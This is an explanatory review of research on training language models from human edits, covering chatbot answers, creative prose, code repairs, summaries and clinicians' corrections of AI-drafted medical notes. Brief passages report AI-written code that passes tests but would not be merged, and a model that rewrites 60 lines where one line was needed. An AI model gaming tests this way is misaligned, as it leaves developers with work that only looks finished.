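NVIDIA also had eight in-house annotators, three for each prompt, compare Nemotron's answers with the edited ones on 50 general prompts. The order of the answers varied so that it wouldn't reveal which one was edited. For six prompts, at least one annotator judged both answers invalid. Among the other 44, the edited answer was better in 16 cases (only "slightly better" in 13 of them), worse in 7 and about the same in 21.

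This is encouraging but weak evidence. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would happen about 9% of the time. The prompts included no coding tasks, so the check can't confirm the results on Arena Hard, where coding dominates. The system tested was the version that had done best on Arena Hard. It produced several drafts, edited them using many comments and picked the best result, while Nemotron wrote one answer, so the check doesn't isolate the effect of a single edit.

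A separate Arena Hard experiment measured what editing added to picking the best of several answers. Nemotron wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model chose one. This scored 88.5 (interval 87.3 to 90.0). Editing eight answers, with 16 useful comments on each, and letting the same reward model choose among them scored 91.0 (interval 90.0 to 92.2). Both methods generated about the same amount of text. This is the paper's best evidence that editing can improve on selection alone, although the edits were made by a model that had learned from people, not by people.

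### Training on the edited and the unedited answers

The HelpSteer3 experiments show how well a model can learn to edit, not whether edited answers make better training data. A developer could test the training value of the edits by training one model on the 14,461 original answers and another on the edited versions, then comparing the two on new prompts. Wang and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also didn't ask readers to compare the originals with the human edits, so the paper doesn't directly measure whether the edits improved the text.

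A useful addition would be a third model trained on a strong model's own answers to the same prompts. Some of the original answers came from models with only 2 billion parameters, so an edit could greatly improve one and still leave it worse than what Nemotron would have written. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues described this problem.

The closest test used edits by the trained editing model. NVIDIA ran the full system on about 22,000 prompts, starting from Nemotron's answers, and trained three models by SFT on the results. Llama 3.3 rose from 62.4 to 88.8 on Arena Hard, but it was learning from a stronger model's answers, so it would probably have improved without the editing. Nemotron's rise from 85.0 to 88.4 is more informative because the edits started from its own drafts, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. But each training answer was also the best of eight. Training another copy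 of Nemotron on the best unedited drafts would have shown how much of the gain came from editing.

Later papers have made more use of HelpSteer3's prompts and reviews than of its edits. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds 40,476 human comparisons, but each compares two model answers rather than an original with its edit. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba used the human reviews to train reward models that explain their choices. They found that even strong models often picked the right answer for a bad reason, and that rewarding explanations similar to the human ones made the models' choices more accurate.

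*RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), another NVIDIA paper, gives an idea of how much reviewers differ. The researchers used a language model to turn the reviews into about 1.2 million yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an answer was clear. They kept only judgments on points that all of an answer's reviewers had raised in some form, which, along with a few smaller filters, left about 100,000. Reviewers who gave an answer similar verdicts mostly wrote about different things, so an edit based on one person's review would probably miss much of what others would want changed. However, the filter was strict, and a reviewer who doesn't mention a fault may still agree that it exists.

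*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes a smaller experiment, on different data, that compares revised answers with rankings. Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 277 pairs of original answers and versions revised to fix the passages that annotators disliked. This model was better than one trained on ordinary rankings of two answers, even when the revision fixed only the first disliked passage. As in D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' experiments, the choice of loss mattered. APO-down worked best for the revised pairs and DPO for the rankings.

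## Professional writers editing model-written prose

To test whether human edits improve creative writing by language models, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers with graduate training in creative writing to edit model-written paragraphs. The resulting dataset, LAMP, has 1,057 paragraphs and 8,035 edits. Writers who hadn't seen those paragraphs then ranked the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. NVIDIA didn't ask readers whether its human edits had improved the answers.

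### What the writers changed

The researchers collected paragraphs, about three quarters of them literary fiction, from *The New Yorker*, *The New York Times* and an advice column, and had GPT-4o turn each into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then each answered a share of the instructions. The prompt told the models to avoid clichés and ornamental language, but they produced plenty of both.

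In a pilot study, eight writers used their own words to label the faults they found, and the researchers merged about 50 labels into seven categories. The most common categories in LAMP were awkward wording (28% of edits), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary exposition (18%) and clichés (17%). The other three were purple prose, lack of detail and inconsistent tenses.

In one edit, a writer changed the model's sentence "Janet lay in bed each night, her mind a whirlpool of restless thoughts" to "Each night, Janet lay prone in her bed and unable to sleep". The edit removed the cliché, but "prone" means face down, a detail that wasn't in the original.

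The writers rated the three models' paragraphs about equally and made similar kinds of edits to them. Editing cost about $4 a paragraph, which is within the range Lambert gives for collecting a single human preference.

### The blind ranking

Twelve of the 18 writers returned as judges. Each ranked three versions of a paragraph: the original, another writer's edit, and an edit by the model that had written the original. For half of the 200 paragraphs, the model chose which passages to rewrite. For the other half, it rewrote the passages that the human editor had marked. Three judges ranked each paragraph, which gave 600 rankings. The table shows the average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst:

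| Who chose the passages for the model's edit | Original | Writer's edit | Model's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 2.55 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| The writer | 2.47 | 1.53 | 1.99 |

This is much better evidence than the editors' own before-and-after scores, since editors have a reason to think their changes helped. The baseline, the same paragraph just before editing, is also the right one.

Judges ranked the writer's edit first 65% of the time and the original last 60% of the time. Given these figures and the average ranks, judges must have placed the edit above the original in roughly 76% to 85% of rankings. If a developer always ranked the edited version first, as Meta did, an individual judge would disagree in about one case in five. A training target of about 0.8 for such pairs, instead of near certainty, would fit this result well.

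The researchers measured agreement between judges with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all judges give the same ranking. It came to 0.505, which they call moderate. But three judges ranking at random would average 0.33, not 0. A clearer measure is the average correlation between two judges' rankings, which follows from *W* and the number of judges, *m*:

$$\bar{r} = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} = \frac{3 \times 0.505 - 1}{2} \approx 0.26$$

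Based on the average ranks, the correlation would have been about 0.26, almost the same as the actual figure, if each judge had ignored the paragraph and ranked writers' edits first as often as the whole group did. (This assumes that the researchers calculated *W* for each paragraph and averaged the results.) The judges therefore shared a general preference for edited text but hardly agreed on which paragraphs were exceptions. When an edited version lost to the original, the cause was probably more often one judge's taste than an obvious editing mistake.

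### Whether other readers would agree

The judges came from the same group as the editors. They had learned the same seven categories and spent hours removing the same kinds of phrases, so they may have favored edits that other readers wouldn't notice or want.

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, found that trained writers preferred human text to model text far more often than lay readers did. They had 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programs, imitate well-known authors, and gave the same task to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In blind comparisons, the majority verdict favored the human text in 82.7% of cases among the writers and 44.0% among college-educated lay readers. Lay readers tended to praise writing that was clear and easy to follow, while the trained writers paid more attention to the narrator's voice, the characters'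 inner lives and the imagery.

The lay readers also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so their 44.0% partly reflects inconsistent judgments. The texts were separate attempts at a task, not originals and edits. Still, a developer whose users aren't trained writers can't assume that those users would share the LAMP judges' preference.

The benefit may also be smaller in other genres. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) followed people as they revised scientific abstracts written by humans and by AI, making about 300 small editing actions per abstract. Before revision, the AI abstracts scored higher than the human ones on structure and on "agency" within sentences, but lower on overall coherence. Revision made the AI abstracts more economical but reduced their agency, and it didn't significantly change anything else, including coherence.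 The study measured features of the language rather than readers' opinions, so the revisions may have fixed faults that the measurements missed.

### Three editors on the same paragraphs

Three of the LAMP writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One made 9.4 edits per paragraph on average, and the others made 6.0 and 6.3. The overlap between the passages they marked, measured in characters, averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell to 0.23 when overlap counted only if the writers had given the passage the same category.

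The overlap of 0.57 is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each paragraph the writers marked, since two editors who each marked half of a paragraph at random would have an overlap of 0.5. Their agreement on categories is easier to interpret. They chose the same category for about 40% of the text that they both marked, compared with roughly 20% if they had picked categories at random in the proportions found across LAMP, so they agreed more than chance would predict, but not much. Some phrases also fit more than one category, since a phrase can be both a cliché and unnecessary.

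All three writers disliked the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". One shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another deleted it, and the third rewrote it so that the numbers were "barreling over one another as they raced to some unseemly height". Another editor might have cut that last version as purple prose.

Chakrabarty and colleagues regard this variety as a benefit because it keeps edited prose from all sounding the same. The comparison with forecasting partly supports them, since two different sentences can be equally good, whereas two planners who change a forecast to very different numbers can't both be right.

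Whether the variety in the edits harms training probably depends on how the developer uses them. The three edits to the riddle phrase would all teach the model that the original was weak if they were used as preference pairs. If they were used as SFT targets, the model would learn three different replacements and have to divide its probability among them.

Readers could have ranked all three edited versions of the 50 paragraphs against the originals to help separate variety from noise. If all three versions usually beat the originals, the differences between them would be mostly legitimate. If the version with 9.4 edits did no better than the versions with about 6, the extra edits would have added cost without improving the text.

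Some edits are useful only to the person who makes them. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model-written text to match their own style. Some removed dashes and other signs of AI writing, but others changed words, such as "cozy" to "comfortable". A personal writing assistant could learn from that change, but in a dataset for a general model it is noise unless most users prefer "comfortable".

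### Telling editors how much to change

LAMP's writers could make as many edits as they liked, but Artemova, Lucas and colleagues (2024) tried to control the amount of editing in *Beemo*. They had 25 experienced annotators, supervised by two lead editors, edit outputs from ten open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The guidelines recommended changing 20% to 40% of each text. Annotators could reject a text that needed more work or skip one that was already perfect.

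Annotators exceeded the recommended range, changing about 70% of the text on average. They told the researchers that the range was hard to follow and that rewriting a whole section was often more effective than fixing parts of it. GPT-4o changed about 60% and Llama 3.1 70B about 80%, although two of their three prompts also set a limit of about 40%. Some of the excess may come from how the software counted changes, because an editor may consider moving or shortening a sentence a small edit even when the software counts it as a large one.

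The guidelines probably had more influence on what annotators changed. Annotators were asked to make the text sound human, encouraged to add a "personal touch", and told to delete the model's introductory remarks. Edited answers were on average about 15% shorter than the originals, whereas NVIDIA's edits to general prompts barely changed the length. But the two projects used different models and prompts, so the guidelines may not explain the whole difference.

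The two buttons also kept texts that annotators considered perfect or beyond repair out of the 2,187 published examples, much as NVIDIA's exclusions did.

Beemo tests software that detects AI-written text, and it includes no reader judgments of whether the edits were improvements. Some edits clearly improved the text. One model listed the colors in the electronic game Simon as red, blue, orange and green, and the annotator changed orange to yellow. The annotator also added an explanation of how to play, which the prompt hadn't asked for.

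The detection results show that human edits differ from model edits. Given one human-written and one machine-written text, a detector called Binoculars gave the machine-written text the higher score 84% of the time. That rate fell to 61% after humans edited the machine-written text, but only to 78% after GPT-4o edited it and 80% after Llama did. Human editors removed traces of machine writing that the models left in place or put back. However, text that sounds less like a machine isn't necessarily better, and the LAMP judges may have recognized and rewarded human editing.

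### Model edits compared with writers' edits

The model edits in LAMP were clearly better than no edits. By the same calculation as before, judges ranked them above the original about 66% to 75% of the time, and above the writer's edit about 26% to 35% of the time. A developer who can't afford writers could therefore get part of the benefit by using model edits.

That benefit still depended on human edits. For each category of fault, the researchers gave the model 25 examples of writers' rewrites to copy. They used the same examples for every paragraph, so a small number of human edits could guide a very large number of model edits.

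The model's edits ranked no worse when it chose the passages itself than when a writer chose them. It was therefore reasonably good at finding weak passages but less good at rewriting them. It did best at simplifying purple prose. It rewrote a description of Janet's sleepless nights as "Janet lay in bed each night, unable to sleep", which is arguably better than the writer's version.

Adding detail was much harder for the model. In one paragraph, a character's irritation at a noise turned into calm. The writer added the thought that someone else must be awake too, while the model added another cliché, that the thumping was "almost hypnotic, lulling her into a trance-like state". Human editors seem most valuable when an edit has to add something new rather than remove something bad.

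### A reward model trained on the edits

In a follow-up, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used LAMP to train a reward model for writing quality. They report 1,282 pairs of originals and edits in the dataset, more than in the first paper, and trained on 1,000 of them. The reward model learned to pick the edited paragraph from each pair and to predict the scores that editors had given both versions. The researchers then tested it on five sets of comparisons. The table shows how often it and two OpenAI models agreed with the preferred choice, where guessing would score 50%:

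| Comparison | Reward model | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published authors and model imitations | 99.8% | 7.5% | 67.7% |
| Short stories, ranked by experts | 80.6% | 56.2% | 85.4% |
| LAMP test paragraphs, ranked by writers | 72.6% | 37.8% | 41.4% |
| Published authors and student imitations | 67.3% | 47.7% | 67.5% |
| Model outputs, ranked by the public | 51.0% | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| Average | 74.3% | 40.9% | 64.3% |

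The LAMP row is good evidence that the edits contained information the language models lacked. GPT-4o and o3 did worse than guessing, while a much smaller reward model trained on 1,000 edited paragraphs was right 74.3% of the time on average. That average is less impressive than it looks, because the near-perfect first row raises it. A commercial AI-text detector scored 100% on that row, so a model can do well there by recognizing machine writing without judging quality. In the fourth row, where people wrote both texts, the reward model did no better than o3.

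The reward model predicted the public's choices no better than chance. The other models weren't much better, so those choices may be too inconsistent for any model to predict well. But this result and the lay readers' verdicts both suggest that training a model to satisfy professional editors may not make ordinary users like its writing more.

The researchers also tested whether the reward model could pick out better edits. They used SFT to train GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to imitate the LAMP edits, then had each model produce 20 edited versions of each of its own drafts. They discarded versions that the reward model scored below the draft. For 100 drafts of fiction, nonfiction and marketing copy, nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random remaining version and the highest-scoring version. The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, the random version 2.09 and the draft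 2.26.

The writers therefore preferred the texts that the reward model selected, agreeing with it in 66% of comparisons and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point on its ten-point scale. But the random version was only slightly better than the draft, even after the researchers had removed the lowest-scoring versions. Most of the improvement came from choosing among many edits rather than from editing once. In this experiment, the human edits were more useful for training the reward model than for training a model to edit.

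The researchers didn't include a baseline in which the reward model chose among 20 fresh drafts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the editing step was necessary. They also didn't train a model on the edits to write better first drafts.

The reward model may also have learned to favor edits whether or not they improve the text, because its training pairs always treated the edited version as better and gave it little chance to learn what a harmful edit looks like. When the researchers applied the writers' edits to a test paragraph one at a time, each edit raised the median score by about 0.2. They present this as a sign that the model is sensitive to small improvements. They may be right, but a general preference for edits could produce the same result.

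### Newer models

The LAMP writers edited outputs from 2024 models. In the follow-up, the reward model also scored paragraphs by GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When these models were given detailed instructions about content, their median scores were around 7 out of 10, compared with 8.6 for writing students given the same instructions. When the instructions were brief, the medians for all the models tested ranged from 4.8 to 6.6.

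These scores are weak evidence that people still wrote better. Before scoring the newer models, the researchers retrained the reward model on paragraphs by award-winning authors, each assigned a score of 10, and published work by writing students, each assigned 7.5. The gap between people and models therefore partly reflects the scores the researchers assigned.

Training on good books can also change whether writers prefer a model's text, without any edits. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of the author it was imitating, a majority of the trained writers preferred the model's text to the human imitation in 62.2% of cases. An editor from the same group would probably have less to fix in this text, since their peers usually preferred it to the group's own writing. In LAMP, paragraphs that writers rated 2 out of 10 received 10.2 edits on average, while those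 rated 10 received 2.4.

Neither LAMP nor the follow-up covers models released after the spring of 2025. The blind ranking is strong evidence that trained writers could improve the prose of 2024 models, at least as judged by other trained writers, but it is weak evidence of how much they would improve the prose of a 2026 model.

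## Programmers repairing code that fails its tests

Judging an edit to code is less subjective than judging an edit to prose because many programs come with unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and check the results. A repair worked if the program failed its tests before the edit and passes them afterwards.

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used tests to compare human repairs with other training data. In its method, imitation learning from language feedback, a person explains what is wrong with a program and a model repairs it. NVIDIA's reviewers also wrote feedback before anyone edited the answers, but nobody could run tests on the edited answers.

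### Training on repairs and on reference solutions

The researchers used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and MBPP, a set of 974 beginner-level Python tasks. Each task has a description, a reference solution and three unit tests. The model wrote 30 programs per task and never succeeded on about 321 of the tasks.

For each of these tasks, a hired annotator chose a failing program that looked easy to fix, explained the fault in a few sentences, and repaired it with as few changes as possible. One program was supposed to add up the three lowest positive numbers in a list, but it added up the three lowest numbers of any kind. The annotator pointed this out and added one line that removed zero and the negative numbers.

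Chen and colleagues kept a repair only if it passed every test, the feedback was correct, and the edit distance was under half the length of the longer program. That left 195 repairs, which took 27 minutes and cost $23 each on average. Annotators could also skip a task if every program needed extensive correction, so the 195 repairs can't be used to estimate how often their repairs failed.

The researchers then used human repairs of 44 tasks to train a second copy of the model to repair programs from feedback. Given 30 attempts at each of 128 other tasks, it produced at least one working repair for 61% of them, or 78 tasks. Finally, they trained fresh copies of CodeGen-Mono by SFT on different answers to those 78 tasks and tested them on 100 new ones:

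| Training data | Pass rate, one attempt | Pass rate, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Human repairs | 33% | 68% |
| Model repairs guided by human feedback | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's feedback and repairs, one example in the prompt | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's feedback and repairs, two examples in the prompt | 25% | 59% |

The ten-attempt rate is the chance that at least one of ten programs passes. If *c* of *n* sampled programs are correct, the estimate for *k* attempts is

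$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 3 correct programs out of 30, this gives 10% for one attempt and 72% for ten.

The paper gives no margins of error for these pass rates. The 3-point gap between human and model repairs could easily be due to chance on 100 test tasks. The 11-point gap between human repairs and reference solutions is more convincing, though it comes from only 78 training examples.

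The comparison also put human repairs at a disadvantage. Annotators had repaired the code for all 128 tasks, but the researchers trained only on the 78 that the model could also repair. A developer who had paid for the human repairs would have trained on all 128.

Annotators worked only on failing programs, so they couldn't break a correct one, and the tests removed repairs that didn't work. Since both are usual risks of human editing, the result is little evidence about edits that haven't passed a check.

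### Whether repairs are easier to learn from

Surprisingly, correct reference solutions lowered the one-attempt pass rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that these solutions were unlike anything the model would write. A repaired program keeps most of the model's own code, so the model needs to change less to learn from it. The repair also targets a mistake the model makes.

They tested this idea by measuring perplexity, which shows how unexpected a text is to a model:

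$$\text{PPL}(y') = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y'_t \mid x,\, y'_{<t})\right)$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average SFT loss per token. It is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 10 if the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In the library example, six words have a probability of 0.9 and the corrected "4" has a probability of 0.05, so the edited answer has a perplexity of about 1.7.

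The data support the explanation only weakly. Chen and colleagues describe the perplexities of the reference solutions, human repairs and model repairs as similarly distributed. The reference solutions include more programs with a perplexity above 100, and a few such programs could matter in a set of 78. But the researchers didn't remove those programs and retrain, which would have tested the explanation directly.

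Wu, Tam and colleagues ran a closer test on MBPP with newer models in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025). The table shows relative changes in Llama 3 8B Instruct's scores after training. The other tasks covered mathematics, database queries and science questions.

| Training data | Average perplexity | Change on MBPP | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
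| Reference solutions | 4.83 | −2.2% | −34.7% |
| Reference solutions reworded by the model | 1.69 | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| The model's own correct answers | 1.16 | +1.6% | +3.1% |
| Reference solutions, unlikely tokens left out of the loss | not given | +3.2% | −0.2% |

Training on unfamiliar text clearly made the model forget other skills, but the results for MBPP itself are less clear. The reworded solutions did more damage than the originals despite having much lower perplexity, even though the researchers had removed incorrect ones, so familiar wording alone doesn't make good training data.

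Leaving out unlikely tokens worked well here, but it would be a poor way to learn from edits. Wu and colleagues excluded tokens with a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 0.4. In the library example, that rule would exclude the "4", the only word the annotator changed.

### Summaries, which have no tests

The same research group tried the method on summaries of Reddit posts in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022). The researchers themselves wrote feedback on 100 model-written summaries. A model then wrote 20 revisions of each summary, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on the revision most similar to the feedback. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 51% of the time, but with only 100 test posts the standard error was 5 points.

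A larger experiment gave a more modest result. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023), hired annotators wrote feedback on 5,000 summaries and also wrote their own summary of each post from scratch. Evaluators preferred the annotators' summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 72% of the time, which made them a harder standard to beat. GPT-3 beat them in 31.3% of comparisons when trained on revisions, 28.9% when trained on the human summaries, and 27.3% when trained on the unrevised ones, with standard errors of about 1.7 points. In a second evaluation, revisions and human summaries were almost tied, at 36.0% and 35.4%.

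The human summaries weren't edits, so this experiment doesn't show how well human corrections of the drafts would have worked. Training on the human summaries gave no better results than training on the revisions, even though the revisions were of lower quality.

Feedback also contributed less to the revisions than the method's name suggests. When the model revised a summary without feedback, evaluators preferred the revision to the original 59.4% of the time. Human feedback raised this to 63.9%, and choosing the best of five revisions raised it to 69.1%. Feedback saved little labor, since annotators spent about 183 seconds on it and 196 on writing a summary. Comparing two summaries took 62 seconds. A reward model trained on those comparisons picked the best of 64 summaries by an untrained model, and this worked better than fine-tuning on any of the SFT data.

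Without tests, the researchers had to ask a language model which revision best followed the feedback. The model's choice beat a random revision 56% of the time, while the longest revision did so 65% of the time.

The summary results also suggest that familiar text does not always change a model less. GPT-3 assigned the revisions a higher probability than the human summaries, as the researchers expected. But training on the revisions moved the model further from its starting point, with a divergence of 1.10 compared with 0.55 for the human summaries. The researchers measured this on text the models wrote without any prompt, so it may not reflect how much the models' summaries changed.

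### Feedback from newer models and from the tests

Model-written feedback was poor in 2023. Chen and colleagues inspected 50 of InstructGPT's comments on failing programs and found that 14% identified nothing to fix and 8% were irrelevant. They predicted that the gap between human and model feedback would narrow as models improved.

Later results fit that prediction. In *FeedbackEval* (2025), models repaired a program on the first try 53.1% of the time with minimal feedback, 57.9% with test results, and 62.9% with comments from a model playing an expert. The simulated expert had access to the correct solution, which inflates the last figure. Before its repair training, CodeGen-Mono had succeeded only 2% of the time with human feedback, though on different tasks.

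Some researchers now train models on feedback without asking people for anything. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, have a model write a program, run it, and show the same model the error messages and failed tests. The model doesn't write a repair. Instead, it recalculates the probability of each token in its first attempt, now that it has the feedback *f*. The training signal for a token is

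$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose a program should stop before *n* but includes it, and the feedback points this out. If the feedback lowers the faulty token's probability from 0.6 to 0.06, that token's signal is −2.3, and training makes it less likely. Tokens whose probability barely changes have a signal near zero. A human repair also shows which part of a program was wrong, but here the model infers this from the error message.

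This method scored 48.8% on a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for a strong method that learned only from whether a program passed. The advantage grew with model size. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) is closer to the 2023 method because it uses a model's corrected second attempts to improve its first ones.

Error messages don't always help. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied a version of Hübotter and colleagues' method to code for graphics processors. This version scored 26.3% with feedback from running the code and 30.4% without it. The researchers think the error messages may have given their 120-billion-parameter model no new information.

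### What the tests miss

A program can pass its tests and still be a poor example to learn from. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers of real software projects would not have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed automated tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers reviewed 296 changes. Unlike human programmers, the AI systems had no chance to respond to comments.

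Good repairs can also fail tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so a correct solution that works differently may fail. A developer who filters edits with such tests will discard some correct ones.

Tests also miss unnecessary rewriting. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small bugs into each of 400 correct programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One program needed only a single changed line, but GPT-5.4 added 60 lines. Both repairs passed the same five tests. Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the excess changes by about a third and raised the pass rate by 2.3 points.

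Chen and colleagues' limit on edit distance guarded against large rewrites, and a developer who replaces human repairs with model repairs still needs a similar safeguard. Training on small repairs alone isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning taught a model to fix the kinds of bugs in its training data but didn't help it much with other kinds. Reinforcement learning that rewarded small edits did better on unfamiliar bugs.

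### Edits from developers at work

Programmers also correct AI-written code in their own work, usually without tests that a researcher could run. In *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026) collected 53,600 edits that 1,141 developers made to code suggestions they had accepted. Developers abandoned 31% of the suggestions within 15 minutes. Deleting a suggestion shows that the developer didn't want it, but doesn't provide better code for a model to imitate.

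Of the saved edits, 56% changed what the code did. Some of these probably fixed mistakes, but others may have added features that the developer only thought of later. Training a model to produce the final version could therefore teach it to guess at features nobody had yet asked for.

Liang and colleagues trained six small models to predict the final code from a suggestion and the developer's first edit. The training made their predictions closer to what developers wrote. On 15 problems designed to have clear answers, the best trained model scored 0.53 out of 1, compared with 0.71 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The trained models changed an average of 1.5 lines unnecessarily, compared with 3.5 for the leading models, but they tended to rely too much on the developer's edit and leave unfinished code as it was.

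Microsoft uses recorded edits on a larger scale. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next change, trained partly on what developers did next in recorded sessions. Microsoft has a language model check each example instead of running tests. The 14 criteria include whether the edit is correct, necessary and consistent with the developer's intent. Another step rewrites badly formatted examples without changing the edit's purpose.

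Microsoft then tested the trained model on randomly chosen users. The first version showed suggestions 6.77% faster than the three separate models it was meant to replace or work alongside, with no statistically significant drop in how many suggestions people accepted. The test compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much the human edits or the filter contributed. Unlike NVIDIA's editing data, Microsoft's training data includes cases where the right response is to change nothing, and Microsoft uses a separate filter for these. The company found that models did better with real users when this separate filter favored making no edit in doubtful cases.

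## Clinicians correcting drafted medical notes

Many doctors now use an ambient scribe, a program that records a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. The doctor corrects the draft and signs it into the patient's medical record. These corrections are appealing as training data because they come from experts who are responsible for the result and would make them anyway. Training on them can still make the model worse, even when they make the note more accurate, because the doctor has examined the patient and the model has only a transcript of the conversation.

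### A correct edit that teaches a model to guess

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that her right knee has hurt for two weeks, that it is worse on stairs, and that she takes ibuprofen. The doctor examines the knee and sees some swelling but doesn't mention it aloud.

- Original output, *y*: "Patient has had left knee pain for two weeks. Takes ibuprofen."
- Edited output, *y'*: "Pt has had right knee pain for two weeks, worse on stairs. Mild swelling on exam. Takes ibuprofen."

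The edited note is better, and the line about swelling will help the next doctor who reads it. A model can also learn something useful from "right" and "worse on stairs", because both are in the transcript and the model should have included them. But it couldn't have produced the line about swelling from the transcript, which doesn't mention it.

Let *z* be what the doctor knows and the model doesn't. A model that minimizes the SFT loss has to average over everything *z* might be:

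$$p(y' \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y' \mid x, z)$$

Here *p*(*z* | *x*) is the probability of each possible finding, given the transcript. Suppose that after 100 visits with transcripts like this one, doctors added "mild swelling" to 40 notes, "no swelling" to 35 and nothing to 25. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly will report a finding 75% of the time, although it has no examination to base it on. If it always picks the most probable next word, it will write "mild swelling" for all 100 patients, including the 35 whose knees weren't swollen. Training on more notes of the same kind would only make its guesses match the proportions more closely.

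DPO has the same problem because it trains the model to prefer a note with the finding to a draft without it. Demand planners can't cause this problem in their software, even when they make poor use of information it lacks, because it learns from actual sales and not from the planners' numbers.

An edit is grounded if the inputs the model received support it, and ungrounded if they don't. An ungrounded edit may be perfectly true.

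### What clinicians change, and why

Someone needs to correct these drafts. The pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of drafted notes had no significant errors, but a few had errors that could have caused serious harm if nobody had caught them.

Most edits concern medical facts. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Tests, procedures and orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medications in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Only 11.6% involved changes of terminology, and 7.2% involved tone or certainty. (One passage could count in several categories.)

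The texts alone don't show which of these edits a model could learn from. In one of the study's examples, a clinician changes the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, from "one pump BID" to "500 mg BID" (BID means twice a day). This is a good training example if the patient mentioned the dose during the visit, but if the clinician looked it up in the chart, it teaches the model to make up doses. Guo and colleagues had no recordings to compare with the notes and didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct.

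*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of why clinicians make these edits. It draws on interviews with 30 clinicians at the same institution who used Abridge's AI scribe. Some of their edits fixed mistakes that a better model could have avoided. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. Another included a chemotherapy order for someone else, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss.

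Other edits added details that the recording couldn't capture. Ten of the 30 clinicians said they had started to describe such details aloud, such as which arm a patient was pointing to. Edits that add these details are then grounded in the recording. If the doctor in the knee example had mentioned the swelling aloud, the line about it would have been a useful correction of something the model missed.

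Clinicians also edit for insurers and lawyers. One neurosurgeon described making sure a note said how many weeks of physical therapy the patient had tried, because insurers want to know before they approve an operation. Another doctor had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the patient turned out to have it.

Changes like the one about lupus seem to be common. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) reports that when clinicians replaced part of a draft, they added hedging more often than they removed it, and that the pattern varied by vendor and specialty. Some of this hedging restores doubt that the doctor expressed during the visit. One clinician complained that the AI wrote a diagnosis as definite after the clinician had said "possibly." A model should learn from that correction, but it's less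 clear that it should learn to hedge when the doctor was confident and only wanted legal protection.

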